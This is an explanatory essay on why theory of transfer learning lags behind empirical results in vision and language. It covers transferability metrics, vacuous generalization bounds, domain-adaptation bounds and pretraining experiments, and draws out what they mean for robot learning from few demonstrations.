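# Why theory for transfer learning lags behind its successes in vision and language, and what that means for robotics

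## What transfer learning is, and what a theory of it should predict

Transfer learning means training a model on one task and then reusing it for another, usually one with far less data. This is standard practice with neural networks. Teams that need to detect objects in photographs or classify documents often adapt a network that somebody else trained on a huge collection of images or text, such as an ImageNet classifier or the language model BERT. No theory yet reliably predicts from the pretrained network and the new task, before any further training, whether the reuse will help and by how much.

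Suppose a robotics group wants an arm to pick up a mug and hang it on a hook. An operator steers the arm through the motion 100 times while a camera records the scene and a computer logs the arm's movements. That number is realistic, since *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) and *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use 100 demonstrations per task in RLBench, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks. Because 100 demonstrations is very little data for a network with millions of weights, the group starts from a network already trained to sort photographs from the web into categories.

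Sorting web photographs is the source task, and hanging the mug is the target task. The long first training run on the source task is pretraining. Most of the pretrained network is an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them. Those numbers are the image's representation, or its features. A small last piece, the head, turns the features into an answer. The old head outputs categories like "teapot", which is no use to an arm, so the group throws it away and attaches a new one that outputs movements. Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability in Deep Learning*, describe this swap as the usual procedure. (Encoder and head together now form a policy, and learning one by copying recorded demonstrations is behaviour cloning. Robot control adds difficulties of its own that image classification does not have.)

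The group must then decide which weights to train on the 100 demonstrations. With a frozen encoder, the group trains only the new head. That leaves few weights to fit, but if the encoder's features lack something the task needs, such as the exact angle of the mug's handle, no head can recover it. With fine-tuning, the group also trains some or all of the encoder's weights, starting from their pretrained values. Training from scratch uses the same network but starts from random weights and learns only from the demonstrations.

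### Measuring transfer

A fine-tuned network's failure rate is evidence about transfer only when compared with that of the same network trained from scratch. Suppose the fine-tuned arm fails on 10 percent of its attempts, and the same network trained from scratch on the same 100 demonstrations fails on 8 percent. (Both figures are invented.) Pretraining on web photographs has then made the arm slightly worse, and its decent result came from the demonstrations or from the task being easy.

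In *Features are fate* (2025), Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff turn this comparison into a definition. The transferability is

$$\mathcal{T} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sc}} - \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{tx}}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sc}}$ is the error on new data of the network trained from scratch, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{tx}}$ is the error of the transferred network, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ averages over the target datasets that one might have happened to collect. Both networks have the same architecture and see the same target data. A positive $\mathcal{T}$ is positive transfer and a negative $\mathcal{T}$ is negative transfer. If the invented rates were averages, the mug case would have $\mathcal{T} = 8 - 10 = -2$ percentage points. The averaging matters when data is scarce, since another operator on another day would have recorded a different 100 demonstrations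 and got different error rates.

Negative transfer is an old observation. According to *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020), Rosenstein and colleagues first found it in experiments, and concluded that transfer "may actually hinder performance if the tasks are too dissimilar". The baseline for measuring it took longer to settle. Wang, Dai and colleagues argued in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) that one must run the same algorithm with and without the source data. Comparing against the best method that uses only the target data would mislead, because the methods themselves might account for the gap. If a small purpose-built network beats the group's fine-tuned one, the group should probably deploy the small network, but it still won't know what the web photographs contributed.

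The sign of $\mathcal{T}$ also depends on the amount of target data, as Wang and colleagues point out. With no labelled examples, the scratch network can only guess, so almost any pretraining will beat it. With many examples, it does well, and pretraining on even a slightly mismatched source task can hurt performance. So we can't say whether an encoder transfers to mug-hanging without specifying the number of demonstrations.

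A real experiment close to the mug case shows how much these details matter. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, trained policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose main suites hold 40 single-arm tasks. They kept the part of the policy that generates movements fixed and varied the encoder. One encoder was DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and another was a ResNet-34, an older kind of image network, pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Subtracting their failure rates gives an estimate of $\mathcal{T}$ in each case:

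| Encoder | Failures from scratch | Failures after pretraining | Estimated transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 21.9% | 3.0% | +18.9 points |
| DINOv2, frozen | 21.9% | 22.8% | −0.9 points |
| ImageNet ResNet-34, fine-tuned | 17.9% | 25.5% | −7.6 points |

The same pretrained weights gave a large gain or none, depending on whether the encoder kept training. The frozen policy's 77 percent success rate has to be compared with that of a policy trained from scratch. The −0.9 is best read as zero, because each rate rests on 2,000 attempts, which leaves a sampling error of about a point, and the policies come from a single random seed, with no averaging over training runs or datasets. The ResNet's drop in success is too large for sampling error in the attempts to explain, though a second seed would make the result more convincing. The effect also varied by task suite. ImageNet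 weights raised success from 66.6 to 76.8 percent on LIBERO's suite of long tasks but cut it from 72.8 to 37.0 percent on the suite that varies the goal.

The word "transferability" has other uses. Jiang and colleagues use it to mean the general ability to gain knowledge on one task and reuse it to lower the error on another. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) includes a score that divides the usefulness of the source features on the target task by the usefulness of the best possible features for that task. This ratio runs from 0 to 1, so it cannot show that pretraining did harm. Only the difference in performance from a model trained from scratch can show that.

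### Neighbouring problems

Ordinary generalization asks how well a model does on new examples from the same distribution as its training examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a learner who tastes some mangoes from the Groningen market, then predicts from colour and softness which of the others on display are good. The mug-hanging policy faces the same problem, since it learned from 100 demonstrations and has to work on a 101st case. Transfer learning adds the question of what the web photographs contributed, given that they came from a different source and were used to teach a different task.

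Jiang and colleagues distinguish the task, which they define as the function from inputs to correct answers, from the domain, which is the distribution of the inputs. Either can change between source and target. In domain adaptation, only the domain changes. The group would be doing domain adaptation if it had 10,000 labelled mug-hangings from a simulator and wanted the policy to work on real camera images for which it had no recorded movements. Tahir and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same and the correct answers change. Going from web photographs to a robot arm changes both, so results about either case apply to it only in part.

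Multitask learning trains one network on several tasks together. The group could do this by mixing labelled photographs and demonstrations in one training run and choosing how much weight each gets. The boundary between multitask and transfer learning is blurry. *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning in Linear Regression* (2026) gives the exact condition under which extra data from auxiliary tasks lowers the error on a main task in linear regression, along with the best task weights, and presents this as a contribution to transfer learning. In robotics, though, the training usually happens in sequence. Somebody else has already done the pretraining, and the group may never see the photographs, which would rule out any method that needs to compare source data with target data.

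### Generalization bounds, and when they are vacuous

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on a model's error on new data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from a simple one. It limits how far a model's true error can exceed its training error, and it holds except with a small probability $\delta$ that one picks beforehand:

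$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \;\le\; \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\left(\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here $R(h)$ is the true error of the model $h$, $\hat{R}(h)$ is its error on $m$ independent training examples, and $\Delta$ is the range of the error measure, which is 1 if errors run from 0 to 1. $P(h)$ is a weight one assigns to every possible model before looking at the data, with larger weights for models that compress to fewer bits. If a model compresses to $C$ bits, $\log 1/P(h)$ is at most $C\log 2 + 2\log C$.

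In the mug example, a demonstration's error is the share of its moments at which the policy's movement differs from the operator's by more than some tolerance. Each demonstration counts as one example, because successive moments within it are not independent. The encoder is frozen and was chosen before any demonstrations were recorded, so only the head has to be described. Suppose the head compresses to 1,000 bits, which is very small, and we accept a 5 percent chance that the bound fails. With $m = 100$, the square-root term is 1.88. The theorem then limits the true error to the training error plus 188 percentage points, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 100 percent.

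That statement is correct but vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing, because no error rate exceeds 100 percent. With 100,000 demonstrations, the same term shrinks to 6 percentage points and the bound becomes informative. Fine-tuning loosens the bound, which must then also account for the encoder's changed weights. Chen and colleagues' DINOv2 encoder has 22.1 million weights, and even at one bit per weight, the term for 100 demonstrations rises to about 277, or 27,700 percentage points.

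*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the clearest example of a vacuous bound, an upper limit on error above 100 percent. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a bound vacuous if random guessing would already satisfy it. By that standard, a limit of 92 percent is vacuous for a choice among ten equally likely categories, because guessing is wrong 90 percent of the time.

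A non-vacuous bound can still be on the wrong quantity. The first language models with non-vacuous bounds were so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) then gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes well. But these bounds only cover the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) after passages that occurred in the training text, not after new passages or on a new task.

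### Explaining, guaranteeing, predicting

A theory of transfer could explain a success afterwards, guarantee that the error stays below some maximum, or predict before training on the target task whether pretraining will help. Doing one of these well implies little about the others, so each theory described below has to be judged on all three.

Explanation is the easiest to fake. Suppose the mug arm works, and somebody notes that the encoder's features already distinguished handles from rims, so the head had little left to learn. This may well be true, but one could have said much the same in advance about the frozen DINOv2 encoder on LIBERO, which gained nothing. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related complaint about ordinary generalization. Many researchers explain the success of large networks by a preference for "simple" solutions. In the classical theory, a theorem links the simplicity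 of a class of models to good generalization, but no such theorem covers the simplicity of an individual model. A better explanation derives the error from the set-up. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) does this for a very simple kind of linear network, and describes an end-to-end theory of how networks reuse and refine features as having remained elusive.

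The bounds above are meant to provide guarantees, but the classical ones do not cover transfer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists transfer learning among the subjects that worst-case theory leaves out. Newer work by Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Escaping Parameter Space*, does give a guarantee for transfer. It uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder and classifies each new image by a vote among the labelled images with the most similar features. The researchers hold back a fifth of the labelled target data, about 10,000 images, count the mistakes on it, and convert the count into an upper limit on the error rate that holds with 95 percent probability. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the measured error is 20.9 percent and the guaranteed maximum is 23.1 percent, which is a tight bound.

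The bound's tightness depends on those 10,000 images. If the group held back 20 of its 100 demonstrations, scored each as right or wrong, and saw no mistakes, the same formula would guarantee only that the error is at most 26 percent. Such an upper bound also doesn't determine the sign of $\mathcal{T}$. Upper bounds on both networks' errors can't show which error is smaller, so guaranteeing positive transfer would require an upper bound on the transferred network's error that is below a lower bound on the scratch network's error.

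The group would most like to predict $\mathcal{T}$, because measuring it directly means training two policies and running both many times on a real arm. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that theory should move toward accurate predictions of average behaviour and away from rigorous worst-case limits, though they concede that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Tahir and colleagues write that it is still difficult to predict when transfer will beat training on the target task alone.

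The closest thing to a working tool is a family of scores, computed by running the target data through several pretrained encoders and checking how well the features line up with the labels. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) tested six of these scores on the field's standard benchmark of 11 image networks. It measured how closely each score's ranking matched the networks' true order after fine-tuning, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best score, LogME, averaged 0.57 over six datasets, while a fixed list that ran roughly from the largest network to the smallest and ignored the data averaged 0.91. Differences in score were also a poor guide to differences in accuracy. On a dataset of pet photographs, a LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 2.5 points or of half a point. These scores only rank pretrained networks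 against each other, so the top-ranked encoder could still do worse on the mug than random weights.

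## What pretrained models have achieved in vision and language

The results that a theory of transfer must explain go back a little over a decade. Most of the carefully controlled experiments are in vision, and they usually use networks pretrained on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers knew by 2014 that features from an ImageNet network beat many hand-designed image features at recognizing other objects. They did not know which parts of the network were responsible for this.

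### Which layers carry over

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, split ImageNet's categories at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, added randomly initialized layers on top, and trained the new layers on the other half of the categories. If the resulting network performed as well as one trained entirely on that half, the copied layers were general, whereas a worse result meant that transferring them had hurt performance.

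Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the first layer of nearly every image network detects edges and blobs of colour. Accuracy fell clearly from layer 4 upward, partly because higher layers specialize in their original task and partly because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training. To separate these causes, the researchers copied layers back onto the same half of ImageNet they had come from, froze them and retrained the rest. Accuracy still dropped when the cut came between layers 3 and 6, even though source and target were identical, because the new upper layers could not recover the original arrangement. A frozen encoder can therefore lose accuracy for a reason unrelated to the new task. Specialization accounted for most of the loss only at layers 6 and 7.

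Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss in performance, and the resulting networks beat those trained only on the target half by 1.6 points on average, even though that half held about 645,000 images. Extra training time does not explain the gain, because networks trained just as long on one half alone did not show it.

Features also transferred less well between more distant tasks. Freezing all seven copied layers lowered accuracy by 25 percent when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, compared with 8 percent for a random split. Features from the distant task still outperformed random features.

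### Better ImageNet models, better transfer

For several years, researchers treated ImageNet accuracy as a measure of a network's general usefulness. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested this in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* with 16 networks and 12 target datasets of subjects such as food, birds, cars and textures, each with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the targets was 0.99 with a frozen encoder, 0.96 after fine-tuning, and 0.55 when the same architectures were trained from scratch.

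The 0.99 correlation held only for networks that the researchers had retrained under identical settings. For the versions that other groups had released, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. The cause was a few training choices, including label smoothing (training toward slightly softened answers) and dropout (switching off random units during training). These changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but their effect on frozen transfer was about as large as the difference between the worst and best ImageNet models. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect. New heads trained on two frozen encoders with nearly the same source error can therefore differ greatly in accuracy, and a theory based only on source error can't predict that difference.

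Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but sometimes by very little. The best network reached 93.3 percent accuracy on a dataset of cars after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent from scratch. On aircraft, it reached 89.0 and 88.8 percent. ImageNet contains more car photographs than the car dataset, but it sorts them into 10 broad classes, while the car dataset has 196 classes by make, model and year. Pretraining reliably made training faster. Fine-tuned networks came close to their best performance after 26 passes through the data on average, compared with 444 for networks trained from scratch.

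### Frozen encoders in 2025 and 2026

Current general-purpose image encoders learn from far more images than the ImageNet classifiers in those studies did, and mostly without category labels. Meta's DINOv3, a prominent example, was trained on 1.689 billion curated images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). A "student" network learns to match the outputs of a "teacher" network, and the largest model, with 7 billion weights, then serves as the teacher for a family of smaller ones. Siméoni (2025) reports in *DINOv3* that the model outperforms specialized systems across a broad range of vision tasks without any fine-tuning of the encoder.

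Much of the progress is in dense features, which give a separate list of numbers for each small patch of an image. Tasks such as outlining objects require them. In large models, these features used to get worse during long training runs even as other measures improved. DINOv3 adds a penalty, called Gram anchoring, that keeps the similarities between patch features from drifting.

Siméoni compares the frozen encoder with specialized systems, not with the same network trained from scratch, so the result does not give a value for $\mathcal{T}$. It does show that fine-tuning is no longer always necessary for the best accuracy, as the old rule of thumb held. Fine-tuning still matters in some cases, though. The related DINOv2 encoder improved results on LIBERO's robot tasks only when its weights could change.

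### Language: from one model per task to one model for many

In language, the standard recipe after 2018 came from BERT, a Google text encoder that learned by filling in missing words in books and Wikipedia. To adapt it to a task, such as detecting whether one sentence contradicts another, a team attached a new head and fine-tuned all the weights on labelled examples, so each task had its own copy of the model. Networks with hundreds of millions of weights generalized well after fine-tuning on only hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, which classical theory would not predict. Jiang and colleagues point to a partial explanation from Aghajanyan and colleagues in 2021: pretraining shrinks the new task's intrinsic dimension, the number of adjustable quantities needed to solve it nearly as well as by adjusting every weight.

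OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) performed tasks without fine-tuning on them. It has 175 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next token of text. Users wrote a prompt containing an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples, and the model continued the text. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task in the prompt. A BERT model fine-tuned on the full training sets scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system at the time scored 89.0. In 2021, Google researchers showed with a model called FLAN that fine-tuning once on about 60 datasets phrased as instructions improved performance on kinds of tasks left out of that training. Chat assistants grew out of this work. By 2026, people ordinarily use a language model by describing the task in a prompt, without changing the model's weights.

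This can be made to fit the earlier definition of transfer, though the fit is not obvious. The target data are the 32 examples, the transferred network is GPT-3 with those examples in its prompt, and the baseline is a network of the same size trained on the examples from random weights. That baseline would do little better than guess, so $\mathcal{T}$ would almost always be positive and would add nothing to what the raw accuracy shows. The same model without the examples is a more informative baseline. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2 percent with examples, so the examples added about seven points and pretraining supplied the rest.

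The target task may also not be new. Web text is full of translations, summaries and quizzes with answers, so a model that learns to predict it has already practised many "target" tasks. A good quiz score might then be ordinary generalization to new examples of a familiar task. Prompting is therefore best treated as transfer only in its effect, since training on one objective lowers error on another. It updates no weights and fits no head, so theories of those processes do not cover it.

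### Where pretraining added little

The most awkward results for the standard story came from object detection, where the model must draw a box around each object. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained the same detector on the COCO dataset with and without ImageNet weights. They made two changes for the sake of the scratch model, choosing a kind of normalization that works without pretraining and training for longer. After 180,000 steps the pretrained detector was ahead by 40.3 to 36.8 in average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and placing the boxes well. After 540,000 steps the gap had gone. The researchers then cut down the training data:

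| COCO training images | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

He and colleagues tuned the training settings on the four smaller datasets for the pretrained model, so the tie at 10,000 images may, if anything, understate how well training from scratch can do. At 1,000 images, tuning the settings for the scratch model raised its score to 5.4, still well below the pretrained model's. The point at which training from scratch falls behind also depends on more than the number of images. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, the pretrained model scored 82.7 and the scratch model 77.6 with 15,000 training images. Those images contain about 2.3 objects each, against 7 in COCO, and He and colleagues suspect that this made the data effectively scarcer.

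Pretraining also helped least when detectors had to locate objects precisely. When the score counted only boxes that closely overlapped the object, detectors trained from scratch scored about a point higher than pretrained ones. An encoder can learn to name objects without recording much about exactly where they are. This is a concern for robotics, because a gripper needs precise positions to close on a handle.

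These results come from pretraining on ImageNet, and a larger source dataset can change them. He and colleagues note that a pretraining set 3,000 times larger than ImageNet had added only about 1.5 points on COCO. But *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) cites a study in which pretraining on 300 million labelled images significantly improved COCO detection.

Medical imaging gave similar results. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 photographs of the retina. They scored each network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. A standard ResNet-50 reached 96.4 percent from scratch and 96.7 percent with ImageNet weights. A network with a twentieth of the weights reached 95.8 percent either way. With only 5,000 photographs, pretraining raised the ResNet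 from 92.2 to 94.6 percent and a smaller network from 93.6 to 93.9 percent. Part of the benefit of pretraining, then, was that it helped an oversized network cope with too little data. The pretrained ResNet was still the best option with 5,000 photographs, but it beat the small network trained from scratch by only one point.

Later work weakens the conclusion about medical images but does not refute the measurements. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found that transferred weights changed little during fine-tuning, and least where the gains were largest, which suggests that networks do reuse ImageNet features there. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes SegDINO, which puts a light decoder on a frozen DINOv3 encoder and reaches state-of-the-art results on several types of medical image.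 The two findings do not contradict each other, because outlining an organ is a different task from grading a disease.

The close link between ImageNet accuracy and transfer has held up less well. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 ImageNet networks, with accuracies from 57 to 83 percent, on six datasets collected to solve practical problems. Among networks above 70 percent, they measured how much the target score rose for each extra point on ImageNet. The slope was 0.05 or less for eye disease, skin cancer, cassava leaf disease and land use in satellite images, so ten more points on ImageNet came with at most half a point on those datasets. It was 0.11 for camera-trap photographs of animals and 0.29 for microscope images of proteins.

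The flat slope for the satellite images probably means that the task is already solved, since most networks scored above 99 percent. That doesn't explain the flat slope for the eye-disease images, where stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) still improved the scores. Fang and colleagues suggest that the earlier correlation came from the choice of targets. All 12 of the older datasets came from the web, like ImageNet itself, and a big enough model trained on the web will cover them. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the protein images, which look nothing like web photographs and yet benefited most. The study compares pretrained networks only with each other, so it shows that better ImageNet models stopped helping but doesn't show that pretraining was useless.

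### What fine-tuning keeps

The gain from pretraining sometimes vanishes, so it helps to know what the pretrained weights contribute. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut target images into square blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling small blocks destroys every shape but leaves the set of pixel values unchanged. On photographs and clip art, the advantage of pretraining shrank along with the blocks, which is consistent with the network reusing features for shapes. On rough line drawings, it did not shrink. Pretrained networks also learned at about the same speed at every block size, while networks trained from scratch slowed drastically as the blocks shrank. Some of the benefit therefore does not depend on recognizable visual content, and the researchers attribute it to low-level statistics of the data.

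An experiment by Raghu and colleagues shows that pretraining can also help by setting the scale of the weights. They replaced the pretrained weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance in each layer, which kept the scale but destroyed every feature. With 10,000 retina photographs, the ResNet scored 93.3 percent from ordinary random weights, 94.4 from the rescaled random weights and 94.8 from the pretrained ones. Nearly three-quarters of the gain therefore came without any learned features. This is one network on one task, but it suggests that improvements from pretraining don't always come from transferred knowledge.

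Neyshabur and colleagues also looked at where fine-tuned networks end up. They took two networks with weights $\Theta$ and $\tilde\Theta$, both trained on the same target task, and tested the blends in between:

$$\Theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta + \lambda\,\tilde\Theta, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Blending the weights of two good networks normally produces a bad one. But when both networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, every blend worked about as well as the two networks themselves, and some worked slightly better. Blends of two networks trained from scratch did clearly worse near the midpoint, even when both had started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs also made similar mistakes. The researchers describe the fine-tuned networks as staying in one basin of the loss, a connected region of weights where the error is low.

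Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, add that this region is flat, so small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. They measured the curvature of the loss after training and found it much lower for pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch. They argue that a large source dataset puts the weights in a wide flat region, and that fine-tuning on a similar task doesn't have to leave it. As evidence, they report that the distance the weights travel is roughly proportional to the error on new data. Their figures fit this only loosely. Fine-tuning on cars moved the weights further than fine-tuning on birds (3.70 against 2.38 on their scale) but gave a lower error (14 percent against 21). In these experiments flatness accompanies successful transfer, but the results don't establish that it causes it.

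The two groups disagree about how long to pretrain. Liu and colleagues pretrained a network on photographs of food and fine-tuned it to recognize birds. Transfer improved early in pretraining and then got worse, even as accuracy on food kept rising. Neyshabur and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and saw the benefit rise and then level off. The food dataset is much smaller than ImageNet, so a network may start to memorize its peculiarities sooner, though neither group tested this.

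Liu and colleagues also showed that similar images are not enough for transfer. A network trained to name the objects in a set of photographs transferred well to another object-recognition task. The same network, trained on the same photographs to report the colour of their upper part, did no better than one trained from scratch. In *Meta-learning Transferable Representations with a Single Target Domain*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2020) replaced the lower half of each source image with a noise pattern that identified its label. The network relied almost entirely on the pattern and solved the source task almost perfectly, but fine-tuning it on 500 ordinary images brought no gain.

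These studies all examine the internals of image networks. Neyshabur and colleagues caution that transfer in text differs from transfer in images in its data, pretraining methods and distance between source and target, so the same mechanisms may not explain BERT or GPT-3.

### The facts to be explained

- Early layers of image networks transfer almost anywhere. Later layers transfer less well as the tasks grow apart, and freezing them can cost accuracy even when the task has not changed.
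- The gain over training from scratch shrinks with more target data and longer training, sometimes to zero. Faster training outlasts it.
- Source accuracy tracks transfer closely for networks with the same training recipe and targets drawn from the web. It is a poor guide when either condition fails.
- Visual similarity does not settle the matter. Better ImageNet models helped with protein microscopy and not with leaf photographs, and changing only the source labels can remove the benefit.
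- Some of the benefit survives the destruction of every learned feature.
- Networks fine-tuned from the same weights end up in one connected low-error region, and networks trained from scratch do not.
- Pretraining can succeed completely on the source task by learning features that are useless for the target.
- Some recent encoders do their best work frozen, and large language models take on many tasks with no change to their weights.

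## Two guarantees: similar data and shared features

Theorists have proved two main kinds of guarantee for transfer. The domain-adaptation bound applies to a predictor trained on source data and used unchanged on target data, and it is useful when the two sets of data are similar. The task-diversity bound applies to a pretrained encoder that gets a new head, as in the mug-hanging group's case, and it requires the source and target tasks to share features. Pretraining in practice violates most of the assumptions behind these bounds, and even where the assumptions hold, the bounds are often too loose to rule anything out.

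### Similar data: the domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter. An email service has trained the filter on labelled messages from its current users and wants it to work for a new user, who gets different email and has labelled none of it. The filter $h$ answers yes or no for each message. Its error rate is $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the current users' email (the source) and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the new user's (the target). Leaving aside sampling error, the theorem is

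$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of predictors that training could have produced, such as all linear classifiers on a fixed list of features.

The middle term measures how much the source and target messages differ, ignoring their labels. Any two predictors in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of source messages and some fraction of target messages. The term, $\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of predictors. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 10 percent of source messages and 40 percent of target messages, the term is 0.30.

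The last term, $\lambda$, is the joint error, the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')$ that any predictor $h'$ in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. If the predictor that reaches this minimum misclassifies 2 percent of source messages and 3 percent of target messages, $\lambda$ is 0.05. A large $\lambda$ means no single filter in $\mathcal{H}$ works well for both kinds of user.

Suppose the trained filter has a source error of 0.02. The bound is then 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37, so the filter will misjudge at most 37 percent of the new user's email. That is better than guessing, but few people would deploy a filter based on that guarantee alone. The true error could still be 2 percent or lower.

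The same numbers illustrate the proof. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where the best compromise, $h^*$, is wrong (3 percent) or where the two disagree. On the source, they disagree on at most 4 percent of messages, since each is wrong on 2 percent. Moving to the target can raise the disagreement rate by at most 30 points, to 34 percent. Adding the 3 percent shows that $h$'s target error is at most 37 percent.

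This divergence can be estimated from unlabelled samples, unlike some older measures of the difference between distributions. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a close relative of it by labelling every source input 0 and every target input 1, training a classifier to tell them apart, and converting its error into a divergence. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, but if it separates the two sets perfectly, half the divergence is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Web photographs and frames from a camera fixed above a workbench are very easy to tell apart, so the bound would be vacuous for the mug task even if both sets of images carried the same kind of label.

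Estimating the divergence also adds a sampling term to the bound:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

In this term, $m'$ is the number of unlabelled examples from each side, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of points that predictors in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. A linear classifier on 384 features has $d = 385$. With $m'$ = 1,000,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is 0.42, which is more than the other three terms together. $\lambda$ can't be estimated from unlabelled data, because it depends on the target's correct answers.

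The theory also covers a learner that has a few target labels and minimizes a weighted error, with weight $\alpha$ on the target examples and $1-\alpha$ on the source examples. This weighted error differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda)$. In the spam example, the gap is at most 0.35 when $\alpha = 0$ and 0.035 when $\alpha = 0.9$. Raising $\alpha$ makes the learner rely on fewer examples, so the best weight depends on the divergence and on both sample sizes. The method needs the source data during training, and a group that downloads a pretrained encoder usually doesn't have that data.

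### Identical images, reversed labels

Suppose the source task is to answer 1 when a photograph contains a mug and 0 when it does not. The target task uses the same photographs with the answers reversed. The images are identical, so the divergence is zero. But a predictor that is wrong on a share $e$ of the source photographs is wrong on $1-e$ of the target ones, so the two errors add up to 1 for every predictor, and $\lambda = 1$. A classifier with a source error of 0.02 has a target error of 0.98, and the bound gives 1.02. This bound is vacuous, which is appropriate because the classifier is almost always wrong on the target task.

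Yet this is among the easiest transfer problems. Keeping the encoder and reversing the sign of the head brings the error back to 0.02, and a handful of labelled photographs would be enough to learn that the sign needs reversing. The joint error $\lambda$ measures whether one complete predictor can serve both tasks, whereas the group wants to know whether one encoder can serve both with different heads.

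Comparing images also cannot predict which source task will help when both use the same images. Liu and colleagues used the same photographs for two source tasks, naming objects and reporting colour, but only naming objects helped on the target task.

The bound also does not apply when the label set changes. The same function $h$ appears on both sides of the inequality, and its yes-or-no answer must be right or wrong in both domains. An ImageNet classifier outputs one of 1,000 category names, but a robot arm needs a movement, so the classifier's target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is undefined, and so is $\lambda$. *Domain Adaptation*, a 2009 paper by Mansour and colleagues, extends the approach to arbitrary loss functions, which allows numerical outputs, but it still assumes that source and target outputs are of the same kind.

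Roboticists still find the decomposition useful. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning*, survey 232 works on robot transfer and use the bound's terms to sort failures. They treat a change in how scenes look as a sign of large divergence, and incompatible tasks as a sign of large joint error. For robots with different bodies, they note that the comparison is meaningful only after the observations and actions are aligned. They call the bound an analogy for robot policies, not a guarantee or a computable score, which seems right.

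### Distant datasets that transfer perfectly

One could try to repair the bound by measuring the distance between datasets using inputs and labels together. Tahir and colleagues prove that such distances don't always correlate with error on the target task, though they cite several papers that found a correlation.

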